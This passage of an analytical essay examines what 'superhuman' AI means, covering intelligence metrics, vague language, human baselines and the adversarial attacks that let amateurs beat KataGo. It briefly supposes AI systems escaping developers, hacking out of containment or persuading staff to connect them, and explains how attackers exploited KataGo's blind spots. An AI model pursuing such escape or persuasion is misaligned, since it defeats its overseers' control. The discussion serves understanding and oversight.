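- *V* is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
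- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> is the weight that the environment gets. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.

The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests already rely on it. A test-taker asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 gets credit for 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

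In a toy version of the measure, three environments have complexities of 2, 3 and 10 bits, which makes their weights 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1024. A generalist that earns half the available reward in the two simple environments and nothing in the complex one scores 0.1875. A specialist that earns all the reward in the complex environment and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.001. This is why Deep Blue, the chess machine, does very badly on the measure. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward before, because that program can learn a little about almost anything.

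Nobody can calculate the score exactly, since no program can work out *K* for every environment. There is also no Legg-Hutter score for a typical adult, so nobody can use the formula to decide where AGI begins. The DeepMind researchers say they don't use it literally. They take from it a scale with a theoretical maximum, achieved by an ideal agent called AIXI, and a reason to think systems could approach that maximum gradually, given more computing power and the right algorithms.

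The weights are the most disputed part. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. The weights also depend on the programming language, because the length of the shortest program does. In the toy example, a language that swapped the complexities of the 2-bit and 10-bit environments would put the specialist ahead, 0.25 to about 0.06. Legg and Hutter expect such differences to be small for any reasonable choice of language, but *From AGI to ASI* concedes that the choice may matter in practice.

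Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make a broader objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They too think of general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, but they see no principled way to combine all those goals and environments into one number. For any formula that gives an AI a score of 3.56, they argue, someone could write an equally plausible one that gives a very different score. This makes a precise threshold for general intelligence hard to defend. It is also a problem for the loose view, because a "large gap" in general intelligence seems to need a scale too.

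A ranking doesn't measure how much of something there is. The essayist Mike Brock illustrates this in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026) with the Mohs scale of mineral hardness. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. If intelligence is like the Mohs scale, we might be able to say that an AI ranks above people, but not that it ranks far above them.

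The best reply is that some gaps are obvious on any reasonable scale. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that intelligence isn't a single quantity, but points out that humans still far outclass chimpanzees. Almost any weighting of abilities such as language and toolmaking gives that result. An AI could be far ahead of people in the same way. But this defence only works when the plausible weightings agree, and they won't for an AI that is brilliant at mathematics and poor at running a small business. Whether such an AI is more intelligent than people has no clear answer. The loose view is therefore easier to defend for systems far beyond today's than for systems with uneven abilities, which include the ones people argue about now.

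### The bar for ASI

*From AGI to ASI* favors coarse descriptions, but it sets a fairly demanding standard for superintelligence. An ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. It should also finish at least about ten times sooner, within a year. Together, the experts would put in hundreds of thousands of years of work, roughly the effort of a research field or a large corporation. An ASI must meet this standard on virtually all tasks that people care about, so AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold don't qualify.

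The researchers offer this as a way to give the idea "a bit more flavor", but it covers the tasks, the comparison class, the reliability and every test condition except cost. That is more detail than many writers on the threshold side provide. It isn't a practical test, because it would require assembling 30,000 experts and taking away everything invented since 2010. It is meant to stop readers from imagining something too modest, such as a tireless but ordinary office worker.

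Setting a date keeps the standard for "better than humans" from rising as people's tools and education improve. Without one, in the extreme case, humans could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and asking it to do the task, so no system would ever count as superhuman. The researchers assume that experts limited to 2010 technology and ten years of work couldn't do this. History supports that assumption, since AI researchers had the ten years after 2010 and got nowhere near ASI.

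Comparing an AI with experts from a fixed date is suitable for measuring progress, but less suitable for judging whether people can still control the AI. People reviewing an AI's work in 2030 will have the tools of that year, probably including other AIs. A system could beat the experts of 2010 and still make mistakes that these reviewers would catch. Arguments about control therefore need a standard that is updated as the technology changes.

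The researchers considered an alternative that does move, which they call the "human obsolescence" definition. Under it, an AI is an ASI if it performs about as well alone as it does together with a large group of humans. This closely resembles the "efficient" rung of Yudkowsky's ladder, where human advice no longer improves the machine's play, except that it applies to intelligence in general. They rejected it for two reasons. It might set a much higher bar, because people working with a powerful AI could keep contributing far into the superhuman range. It could also mislead people into thinking humans would be obsolete, when people would still have to direct the AI towards results they find worthwhile. The second reason is more an objection to the name than to the definition. The rejected definition may be better for questions about oversight, because it directly tests whether human involvement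 still improves the result.

### Words like "tall"

Everyday language offers some support for leaving "superhuman" loose. An expensive coffee costs far less than a cheap car, and nobody finds this confusing, because context sets the standard for "expensive". Linguists call such words gradable adjectives. In *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics*, Christopher Kennedy observes that people can communicate with these words even when they are uncertain where the cutoff lies.

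*Explaining vague language* (2024) includes a short proof of why they can. Suppose you know roughly where the cutoff for "tall" might be but not exactly. When someone tells you that a person is tall, the odds of any greater height against any lesser one change as follows:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{chance that the cutoff is at or below the greater height}}{\text{chance that the cutoff is at or below the lesser height}}$$

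The fraction is greater than 1 as long as the cutoff might lie between the two heights, so hearing the word raises your estimate of the height even though you never learn the cutoff.

The same calculation works for the invented test of professional skill, on which the median professional scored 70, the best individual 90 and a team 95. Suppose you hear that an AI is "superhuman" on this test, and you think the speaker is equally likely to be using any of those scores as the cutoff. Beforehand, you thought the AI was four times as likely to score 80 as to score 96. A score of 80 passes one of the three cutoffs and a score of 96 passes all three, so the odds of 96 against 80 rise from 1:4 to 3:4. You have learned quite a lot from a vague word, but 80 is still more likely than 96, and it would be a mistake to plan as if the AI had beaten the team.

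Kennedy also shows that "better than people" and "superhuman" needn't mean the same thing. If Kim is 90 centimetres tall and Lee is 89.5, you can say that Kim is taller than Lee, but it would be odd to say that Kim is tall compared to Lee, because "tall compared to" requires a noticeable difference. Someone who thinks "superhuman" means "better than people" should therefore accept a lead of half a point, while someone who thinks it works like "tall compared to" can argue that half a point is too little.

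It isn't obvious whether "superhuman" works like "bent" or like "tall". Kennedy notes that "slightly" goes naturally with adjectives that have a minimum standard, such as "bent", but not with "tall". A pipe with any bend at all is bent. "Slightly tall" sounds wrong unless it means slightly too tall. "Slightly superhuman" sounds fine, which suggests that any lead might be enough once the comparison class is clear. This supports the threshold reading, but doesn't settle which humans the AI has to beat.

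The comparison with "tall" is also limited because height is a single dimension, so two people with a tape measure can settle who is taller. Kennedy cautions that words such as "clever" and "good", which combine several dimensions, may be vague even in their comparative forms. "Superhuman at chess" is a lot like "tall", but "superhuman" with no task attached is more like "clever".

Even the AI Futures Project, which numbers its milestones, sometimes uses loose language. In a footnote to its December 2025 model, it says it keeps the word "AGI" for when it wants to "vaguely gesture at this whole bundle of concepts". Two section headings in the same post use the word this way. "AGI timelines" introduces a discussion of how long it will take to start reaching the milestones, and "Post-AGI takeoff" covers what happens after AI has reached some of them. The loose term works well in a heading because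 the text underneath names the particular milestone, but it would work badly as the forecast itself. In that post, Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would arrive within three years of an Automated Coder, and so a 40% chance that it would take longer or never arrive. If the milestones are that spread out, a reader won't learn much from a single date for the whole bundle.

### From chess to everything

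The main objection to the loose reading is that it makes equivocation easy. An argument equivocates when it uses a word in one sense at the start and in another by the end. Here is a short example:

1. A superhuman AI could outwit anyone who tried to shut it down.
2. The best chess engine is superhuman.
3. Therefore, the best chess engine could outwit anyone who tried to shut it down.

The conclusion is absurd, since a child could close the program. The first premise is plausible if "superhuman" means better than people at practically everything, including planning and deception, while the second is true if it means better than people at chess. Neither meaning works for both premises, because the broad one makes the second premise false and the narrow one makes the first false. The argument fails because it treats the chess engine as an example of the kind of AI that the first premise describes.

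Nobody is likely to make this mistake about a chess program, but it is more tempting with recent AI, because a single model can now do many different things very well. *From AGI to ASI* lists results from 2026 that include a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the discovery of nearly a thousand security holes in Linux, a widely used operating system. A writer could call the AI behind either result superhuman and conclude that people could not contain it. The proof on its own provides little support for that conclusion, since a talent for mathematics doesn't show that an AI can break out of a computer or talk its way past a guard. The security holes are much better evidence, because finding them is part of breaking out. The word "superhuman" adds nothing to the evidence in either case. The writer still needs a premise that connects the ability the AI has shown with the ability the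 danger requires, and has to defend that premise separately.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel see AI's uneven abilities as a reason to make the comparison strict. But the same unevenness means sceptics are wrong to conclude, when a model fails at something easy, that it can't be outstanding at anything important. A model that miscounts the letters in a word, for example, may still be an excellent hacker.

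In a 2015 radio interview, Bostrom said that machines more intelligent than people could be very powerful relative to us, and made a well-known comparison to gorillas, whose fate depends on what humans do. In a related criticism, *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026), Brock objects that this gives listeners a picture of helplessness without establishing which abilities would put humans in the gorillas' position. A full argument would include what the machine can do and how that becomes power over people who may resist. This is a fair criticism of the comparison when it stands alone, but it doesn't count against loose margins. Someone making the argument has to name the relevant abilities, such as hacking, persuasion and military planning, but can still say only that the AI would be "far better" at them.

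The comparison class can shift during an argument as easily as the task can. Suppose an AI writes better code than the median engineer, a journalist calls it a superhuman programmer, and a manager concludes that nobody at the company could find its bugs. The task stays roughly the same, but the comparison has shifted from a typical engineer to the whole staff. The DeepMind researchers largely avoid this problem by comparing ASI with huge groups of experts from the start.

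A simple way to check for both problems is to replace "superhuman" with a full description, such as "better than the median engineer at writing code", and use the same description throughout the argument. If the argument still holds, using the word did no harm. This is worth trying with both the weakest and the strongest descriptions a reader might have in mind. The argument about copying holds with both, because the advantages of copying don't depend on how good the original AI was. The claim that people can't check a superhuman AI's work fails with the weakest description, because experts could still check the work of an AI that was merely better than a typical professional.

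## The case for replacing the word

If a description such as "better than the median engineer at writing code" can always replace "superhuman", it isn't obvious why anyone should keep the word. Some writers would drop it, and several would also drop "human-level" and "AGI". *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that a familiar shared term creates an illusion of consensus, which makes researchers less likely to discuss what their goals are and should be.

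Yudkowsky's advice is narrower, since he would retire only "human-level" and "human-equivalent" and keeps a superhuman level in his own scale. Both terms suggest an AI with a roughly human balance of skills, about as good as a person at both conversation and arithmetic, which he thinks is unlikely. People also use "human-level AI" to mean general intelligence, although chess programs reached human level without being general. A machine might also be general but less capable than a person. No animal fits that description because the jump from chimpanzees to humans was large, so we have mostly seen general intelligence at human strength.

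Yudkowsky has also noticed that "human-level" works as a "gotcha button". Someone objects that AIs won't have a humanlike balance of abilities, and the conversation moves away from its original topic. The objection is usually correct but often irrelevant, since an AI could be able to write malware even if it couldn't cook. His own term, "par-human", avoids the problem by applying to one domain at a time, but it would invite the same objection if people used it for AI in general.

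### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, want to replace AGI as the goal of the whole field. They sort existing definitions by whether the AI must already be able to do its tasks or only be able to learn them, and by what those tasks must cover: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do. That allows eight kinds of AGI.

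They then require a definition to be feasible, consistent and measurable, and reject all seven entries in their list. Four fail on consistency, mainly because they call a system general when it covers only human or economically valuable tasks. Two fail on feasibility, because no machine with finite resources could do well at such a wide range of tasks. The remaining one fails on measurability, because testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks. OpenAI's definition, "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", appears twice. They first credit it to *Levels of AGI* and reject it as inconsistent, then credit it to OpenAI and reject it as unmeasurable.

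The complaint about consistency depends on the claim that people aren't general either. Evolution made us good at what survival required, and we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots. Goldfeder and colleagues' example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, who is good only by human standards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. Both claims could be true, because only the second is about brains with those limits.

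Much of this is an argument about the word "general". Calling the result "human-breadth AI" would not make a test of whether an AI matches a well-educated adult any better or worse. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that semantics matter a great deal when a term names the goal of an entire field, because researchers who think humans are general will aim too low, at imitating people. That is a good reason for a laboratory choosing what to build, but it is less relevant to a safety team that wants to know whether an AI could get past its reviewers.

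Their feasibility objection is weak against Legg and Hutter's formula. They argue that an agent with finite energy and infinitely many tasks would have almost nothing to spend on each. But the formula's weights add up to a finite total, so a finite (if enormous) set of environments accounts for nearly all of the score, and an agent can concentrate on those.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose the term Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI, as a substitute. An SAI can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress towards it by how fast an AI learns new skills. The new term keeps "superhuman" and explains it as exceeding "humans", without specifying which humans or by how much. The formal definition covers every human task, but the abstract limits the requirement to "anything important that we can do". Goldfeder and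 colleagues concede that they haven't defined which tasks are useful. They also argue against benchmarking progress specifically against people, but showing that an AI exceeds humans requires measuring some humans.

Ranking AIs by learning speed can also favour the wrong system. Suppose two AIs are learning the invented test of professional skill, on which the best individual scored 90. One reaches 75 in an hour and never improves. The other needs a day to reach 75 and a week to reach 95. The first reaches 75 sooner, but only the second beats the best human. A tester would have to choose a target score before comparing speeds, and that means choosing a comparison class.

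Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialised AI systems to outperform general ones. They argue that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry is unlikely to beat a dedicated system at protein folding. They make an exception for a single system that routes tasks to specialised parts of itself, which makes the claim hard to test, because any generalist that did beat a specialised system could fall under the exception. The distinction may matter little for safety, because an AI takeover would probably need several abilities at once, such as hacking and persuasion, and these could come from one model or from several that cooperate.

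### More than human

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024), a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the word "superhuman", which Goldfeder and colleagues keep. At a conference in September 2023, Vallor questioned Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who warns about losing control of superhuman AI. Vallor asked him how a system with no conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. Bengio defines superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". Vallor thinks this treats a human being as nothing more than a versatile machine for completing tasks. If outperforming humans at a task were enough, machines would have been superhuman since the Second World War, when the British computer Colossus cracked a code faster than people could.

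Safety writers can reply that they mean better at tasks, not better as beings, and that nobody thinks a crane with superhuman strength is more than a person. But "superhuman strength" names the ability and "superhuman AI" doesn't, so people are more likely to read the word Vallor's way when it describes AI. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) distinguishes human-like intelligence, which works the way ours does, from human-level intelligence, which achieves as much as ours does. A system could have either without the other. Vallor's worry is, in effect, that a word about what a system achieves leads people to believe something about how human-like it is.

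None of this is a reason to worry less about AI, since a program with no inner life could still break into a power station's computers. Vallor agrees with Bengio that building unpredictable, unreliable AI into critical infrastructure and defence is dangerous, and argues that we can make the case for governing such systems without the word "superhuman". That seems right when the danger is that a system will fail. It is less convincing for Bengio's fear of losing control, which depends on AI being better than people at something, whatever we call it.

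Vallor has since turned against "general intelligence" as well. In a 2025 post quoted in *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), Vallor compared the concept to phlogiston, the substance early chemists thought burning things gave off, and argued that a richer scientific frame can explain whatever the concept once helped explain. In a later talk at the Santa Fe Institute, Vallor urged scientists to help delegitimise it.

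### Power instead of intelligence

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that "slippery concepts" such as superintelligence cloud people's reasoning about advanced AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They split intelligence into capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is its ability to change its environment. They want the discussion to focus on power instead of intelligence because, they argue, power is what determines AI's effects.

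It is useful to distinguish capability from power. A brilliant hacking program on a computer with no network connection is more capable than a mediocre trading program with authority over a bank's reserves, but it has less power. You couldn't tell which program could do more immediate damage just from knowing that the hacking program is superhuman.

According to dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the distinction between capability and power is the heart of Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with people who expect superintelligence. Those people think more capable models will inevitably be more powerful, so they focus on not losing control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume this, and look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation. Separating the two words shows that the two sides need to argue about whether capability leads to power. It doesn't settle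 who is right, since a hacking program kept off the network might persuade an employee to connect it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. The defeats of human-machine teams showed that chess is at least one exception. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI is far better than people at chess, but expect few real-world tasks to be like it. They predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at persuading people to act against their own interests, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. This prediction specifies the task, the people AI is compared with and some of the conditions, but describes the margin only as "meaningfully". It is clearer than most claims about superhuman AI, and it doesn't use the concept of power.

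Narayanan and Kapoor had made the same prediction about forecasting elections and similar events. Even so, Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, understood the comparison class differently, and replied that evolution was unlikely to have given humans the best possible forecasting ability. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor respond that they meant the ability of people with tools, including AI, and never human ability as fixed by biology.

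The guide still includes a role for capability thresholds. It describes plans to turn the team's project for testing AI agents into an early warning system that would detect when agents cross those thresholds in particular domains.

### Naming effects or abilities

"Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, rightly separates this idea from human-level capability. The steam engine transformed society without any intelligence. An AI that could do every office job might change little if it cost more than the staff or if the law prohibited its use. Governments need to know the size of the change when they plan taxes and pensions, but it is a poor warning sign for loss of control, because an AI could escape its developers before it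 had any effect on the economy.

The same review mentions a substitute that names a job, the "AI Scientist". FutureHouse, a non-profit, has adopted this as its target, a system that can generate hypotheses, synthesise the literature and direct experiments by itself.

Business Insider reported in 2024 that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers "powerful AI" to "AGI" because it lacks the "sci-fi" connotations. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats his definition of powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments, and does it better than the most capable people in the world. It can work by itself for days or weeks. The computers used to train it could run millions of copies, each thinking at roughly 10 to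 100 times human speed when it doesn't have to wait for anything.

Amodei's definition is more detailed than most, but some of the detail is puzzling. His list of relevant fields includes programming, mathematics and engineering, which have no Nobel Prize. The definition also includes internet access and the ability to control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, so it assumes some of the power that Narayanan and Kapoor would want an argument for.

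| Substitute | At which tasks? | Better than whom? | By how much? | How reliably? | Under what conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAI | All human tasks and useful others | "Humans" | Not stated | Not stated | After learning, with no time limit |
| Transformative AI | Not stated | No comparison | Size of the social change | Not stated | Only as far as wide use requires |
| AI Scientist | Research | No comparison | Not stated | Not stated | Without human direction |
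| Powerful AI | Most relevant fields and computer-based work | Nobel Prize winners; the most capable people | 10–100 times faster; lead in skill not stated | Not stated | Millions of copies; cost not stated |

Power isn't in the table because it is a different quantity from level of ability. None of the four substitutes specifies how often an AI can fail and still qualify. For example, it is unclear whether an AI that outsmarted a laureate on nine days out of ten and made a disastrous mistake on the tenth would qualify as powerful AI.

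### What new words cost

The field already has many definitions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a two-decade-old survey that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence alone. Anyone who follows the debate now also has to learn "SAI", "powerful AI", and corporate labels such as Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence", which *Pathways to AGI* (2026) discusses.

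New names can be as loaded as the old ones. Subasioglu and Subasioglu propose "True Intelligence" for systems organised along human-like lines. They concede that the name is a value judgement, since it implies other systems aren't truly intelligent, but keep it because the contrast with mimicry is the point of their paper. Narayanan and Kapoor had a similar problem with "normal", which some readers took to mean mundane or predictable. They meant only that we should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. They now think "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, although it wouldn't have conveyed their opposition to the superintelligence view.

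A substitute can also change meaning as quickly as "superhuman" does. Amodei's definition of powerful AI requires only that it be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, and gives it a top speed of about 100 times ours. Shortly afterwards, he asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people who are all "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner", and adds that AI can work hundreds of times faster than humans. When he argues that this could all happen soon, he forecasts AI that is "better than humans at essentially everything", which is again the loose comparison with humans.

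Changing the word also makes older arguments harder to use. Yudkowsky's claim that nobody can predict the direction of a superintelligence's errors applies to an AI that is efficient, in his sense, at everything. Amodei's powerful AI has to outdo a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, but it could still make mistakes that a specialist would predict. A writer who switches to "powerful AI" therefore has to show that Yudkowsky's argument still holds for the weaker system. That extra work may be worth doing, because people who write "superhuman" for both systems can easily miss the difference.

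Plain descriptions of particular abilities avoid most of these problems. Nobody has to learn a new term to understand "better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests". But such descriptions are long, so writers won't repeat them in every paragraph, and journalists will shorten them. The day after Amodei published the essay on powerful AI, Fortune (2026) described millions of AI instances "each operating at superhuman speed".

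## Whether AI and human performance can be compared precisely

To check whether an AI is "better than trained humans", researchers need to know how trained humans perform. They measure this by giving people the same test. The people's score, called the human baseline, is the threshold the AI has to beat, so an error in the baseline sets the threshold too high or too low.

### Making a human baseline

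Researchers often recruit through websites that pay people to take part in studies. For *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), they hired 195 Americans to solve and grade elementary mathematics problems. Participants earned a ten-cent bonus for each correct item, had to pass three attention checks, and could use calculators but not AI. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers hired 424 people with experience of evaluating AI, paid them £15 an hour, and let them consult AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively. This second baseline partly measures people working with AI, so a model could fall short of it and still beat people working alone.

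A precise comparison also requires giving people and machines the same instructions. *GAIN* (2026), a test of when to follow or break a rule at work, gave its human workers the same text as the models and changed only how the workers entered their answers. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends matching the examples and tools too, and testing a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. That sample would be a good baseline for a claim about typical adults but would reveal little about how professionals perform.

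The researchers then have to combine the answers, and their method can decide who wins. Suppose five people answer a yes-or-no question, and each has an 80% chance of being right. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$10 \times 0.8^3 \times 0.2^2 + 5 \times 0.8^4 \times 0.2 + 0.8^5 \approx 0.94$$

An AI that scores 90% on a test can beat the average person but lose to a group that votes on each answer. Averaging people's scores in effect compares the AI with an individual, while voting compares it with a small team. Voting doesn't help when everyone misreads a question in the same way. Forecasting tests involve a similar choice between individuals and crowds.

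### When machines passed people at reading

The best-known dispute about baselines concerns language tests that predate the current generation of AI. When *SuperGLUE* (2019) introduced a collection of language-understanding tasks, its models trailed people by nearly 20 points. Within a few years, seven systems ranked above the human baseline, and some researchers called the results superhuman.

In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) examined claims of superhuman performance in natural language understanding (NLU). At least one of the top five systems beat people on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks. On two versions of SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia, the best systems beat people by 8.3 and 4.1 points.

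On almost every SuperGLUE task, the people had answered only a fraction of the questions given to the machines. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the human score came from 100 questions, about 3% of the test. People scored 89% and the best system 92.4%. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.89 \times 0.11}{100}} \approx 0.03$$

so the human score could plausibly have been anywhere from about 83% to 95% on the full test. The machine's lead of 3.4 points is well within that range.

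Workers earned $23.75 an hour on six of the tasks but only $3.60 on ReCoRD, a reading task where the best system outscored them by 4.7 points. Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that low pay explains part of that gap. This is plausible, but they did not repeat the test with better-paid workers.

Some of the official answers were wrong. According to one passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer is that washing your hair with it is bad. In another question, "mass of the object" is marked correct as a cause of changes in motion, while "the object's mass" is marked wrong. A careful reader can't get both questions right, but a machine might if it has learned patterns from training questions with similar faults. Machines could also benefit from overlap between training and test material. In one study that Tedeschi and colleagues cite, a system's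 accuracy fell from 76% to below 2% when it had seen neither the question nor the answer before.

Some of the faults favoured humans, however. On most SuperGLUE tasks the human score came from a majority vote, which generally raises it. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, researchers averaged individual scores instead, and people still scored higher than machines, 80% to 77.7%. By contrast, SQuAD's first version scored one person's answer against other people's, which probably understated human performance, since two readers can both be right but mark slightly different phrases.

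Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that the claims of superhuman performance lacked good evidence, and conceded that the opposite claim lacked it too. They recommended training and paying the people tested properly, refreshing the test questions, balancing easy and hard ones, and publishing each person's answers so that others can recalculate the human score. They also wanted systems to explain their answers before anyone called them superhuman. Explanations can expose a machine that is right for the wrong reasons, but a system can outperform people without explaining itself, as chess engines do against every grandmaster.

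### Reporting the human score

Human baselines remained a problem as models improved. Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 of these baselines in a 2025 position paper, *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. They found that the usual methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably, and they wrote a checklist for reporting baselines.

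*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets a similar standard for tests of whether AI has dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology. It says developers should state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable gaps. It asked the industry for more sample questions and more detail on how testers had drawn out each model's abilities.

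Better reporting lets readers see which people the AI has beaten, but it doesn't make those people the right comparison for a given claim. A developer that tests its model against ten biology students and describes them in full still hasn't shown that the model beats virologists.

### How amateurs beat KataGo

Even an excellent baseline may only measure an AI's average performance. The clearest example is KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any professional in ordinary play.

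Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program purely to exploit KataGo's weaknesses in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

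So they trained another attacker, which lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones whose danger it fails to detect until too late. This attacker won all 1,048 of its games against the repaired KataGo without search. It also won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo with 4,096 "visits" per move, a measure of how much KataGo searches. With ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games.

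The attacker wins 97% of its games against KataGo, but it is a poor Go player and human amateurs beat it, so the results are hard to fit on one scale of skill. Under the standard Elo formula, a 97% win rate implies that the attacker is about 600 points stronger than KataGo, which is stronger than any professional. A player with that rating should almost never lose to an amateur.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games, then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, enough for a professional to be practically certain of beating anyone. According to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), several other leading Go programs have a similar weakness.

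KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The old attacker soon stopped winning, but began winning again after Wang and colleagues retrained it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and repair. The other replaced its neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design had caused the blind spot. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same work, gives an extra result for the December 2023 version.

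| Defence | Visits per move | New or retrained attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version with more search | 65,536 | 27% |
| Training on more kinds of attack, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

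Tseng and colleagues put the superhuman level at about 64 visits for KataGo, so most of these versions had far more search than they needed to beat the best humans. The vision transformer was weaker and needed about 32,768 visits to play at a top human level. The defences made attacks harder, and it was easy to block any one known attack, but no defence stopped an attacker that could keep training.

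Ordinary play has since given a better idea of KataGo's lead. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played it three times with a two-stone head start. He lost the first game (Lee Bok-jin, 2026, *Segye Ilbo*). He won the second by 4.5 points, the first win by a professional in an official game against KataGo (Cheon Byeong-hyeok, 2026, *Segye Ilbo*), and the third by 11.5 points (Kang Seong-jeon, 2026, *ETNews*). PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, doesn't mention the head start, although two stones is a large advantage at that level. Pelrine, by contrast, could give a KataGo bot a nine-stone head start and still win by using the trick.

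### Is KataGo superhuman?

On the threshold reading, whether KataGo is superhuman depends on whether the threshold is about average or worst-case play. KataGo easily passes "beats the best professional in most ordinary games". It fails Yudkowsky's test for a "weakly superhuman" machine, which must beat all humans most of the time, because Pelrine usually beats it. It is also not "efficient", since an amateur could point out some of its mistakes. KataGo appeared to pass the "weakly superhuman" test until people learned how to beat it in 2022, so a network can lose its superhuman status without changing.

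On the comparative reading, KataGo is far better than people at ordinary Go but worse than an amateur who knows the trick for beating it. That description is accurate, but the word "superhuman" alone leaves out the exception. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* reports that Adam Gleave, who led the attack research, now says "typically superhuman". David Wu, KataGo's creator, says that strong Go programs are superhuman on average but not in the worst cases.

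A LessWrong writer who explained the attack applied a stricter standard. The post was originally titled *Go has been un-solved*, but readers objected that a "solved" game already means one whose perfect play is known. The writer renamed it *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, though "superhuman" is also disputed. Gleave's phrase seems better because it acknowledges that KataGo beats almost everyone.

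Even an average win rate is precise only if the mix of opponents is stated. Suppose that the Go program KataGo wins 99.9% of games against ordinary players and 10% against people who know a trick for beating it. If 1% of its opponents know the trick, KataGo wins about 99% of its games. If half of them do, it wins about 55%. An AI that guards a computer network is likely to face attackers who look for its weaknesses, so its average score against people who aren't looking for them would be a poor guide to its safety.

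### A superhuman physician?

In December 2024, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues released *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. They tested OpenAI's o1 models on five sets of written cases and on records from real emergency-room patients in Boston. The preprint also used "superhuman" in its abstract and discussion, and claimed "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment".

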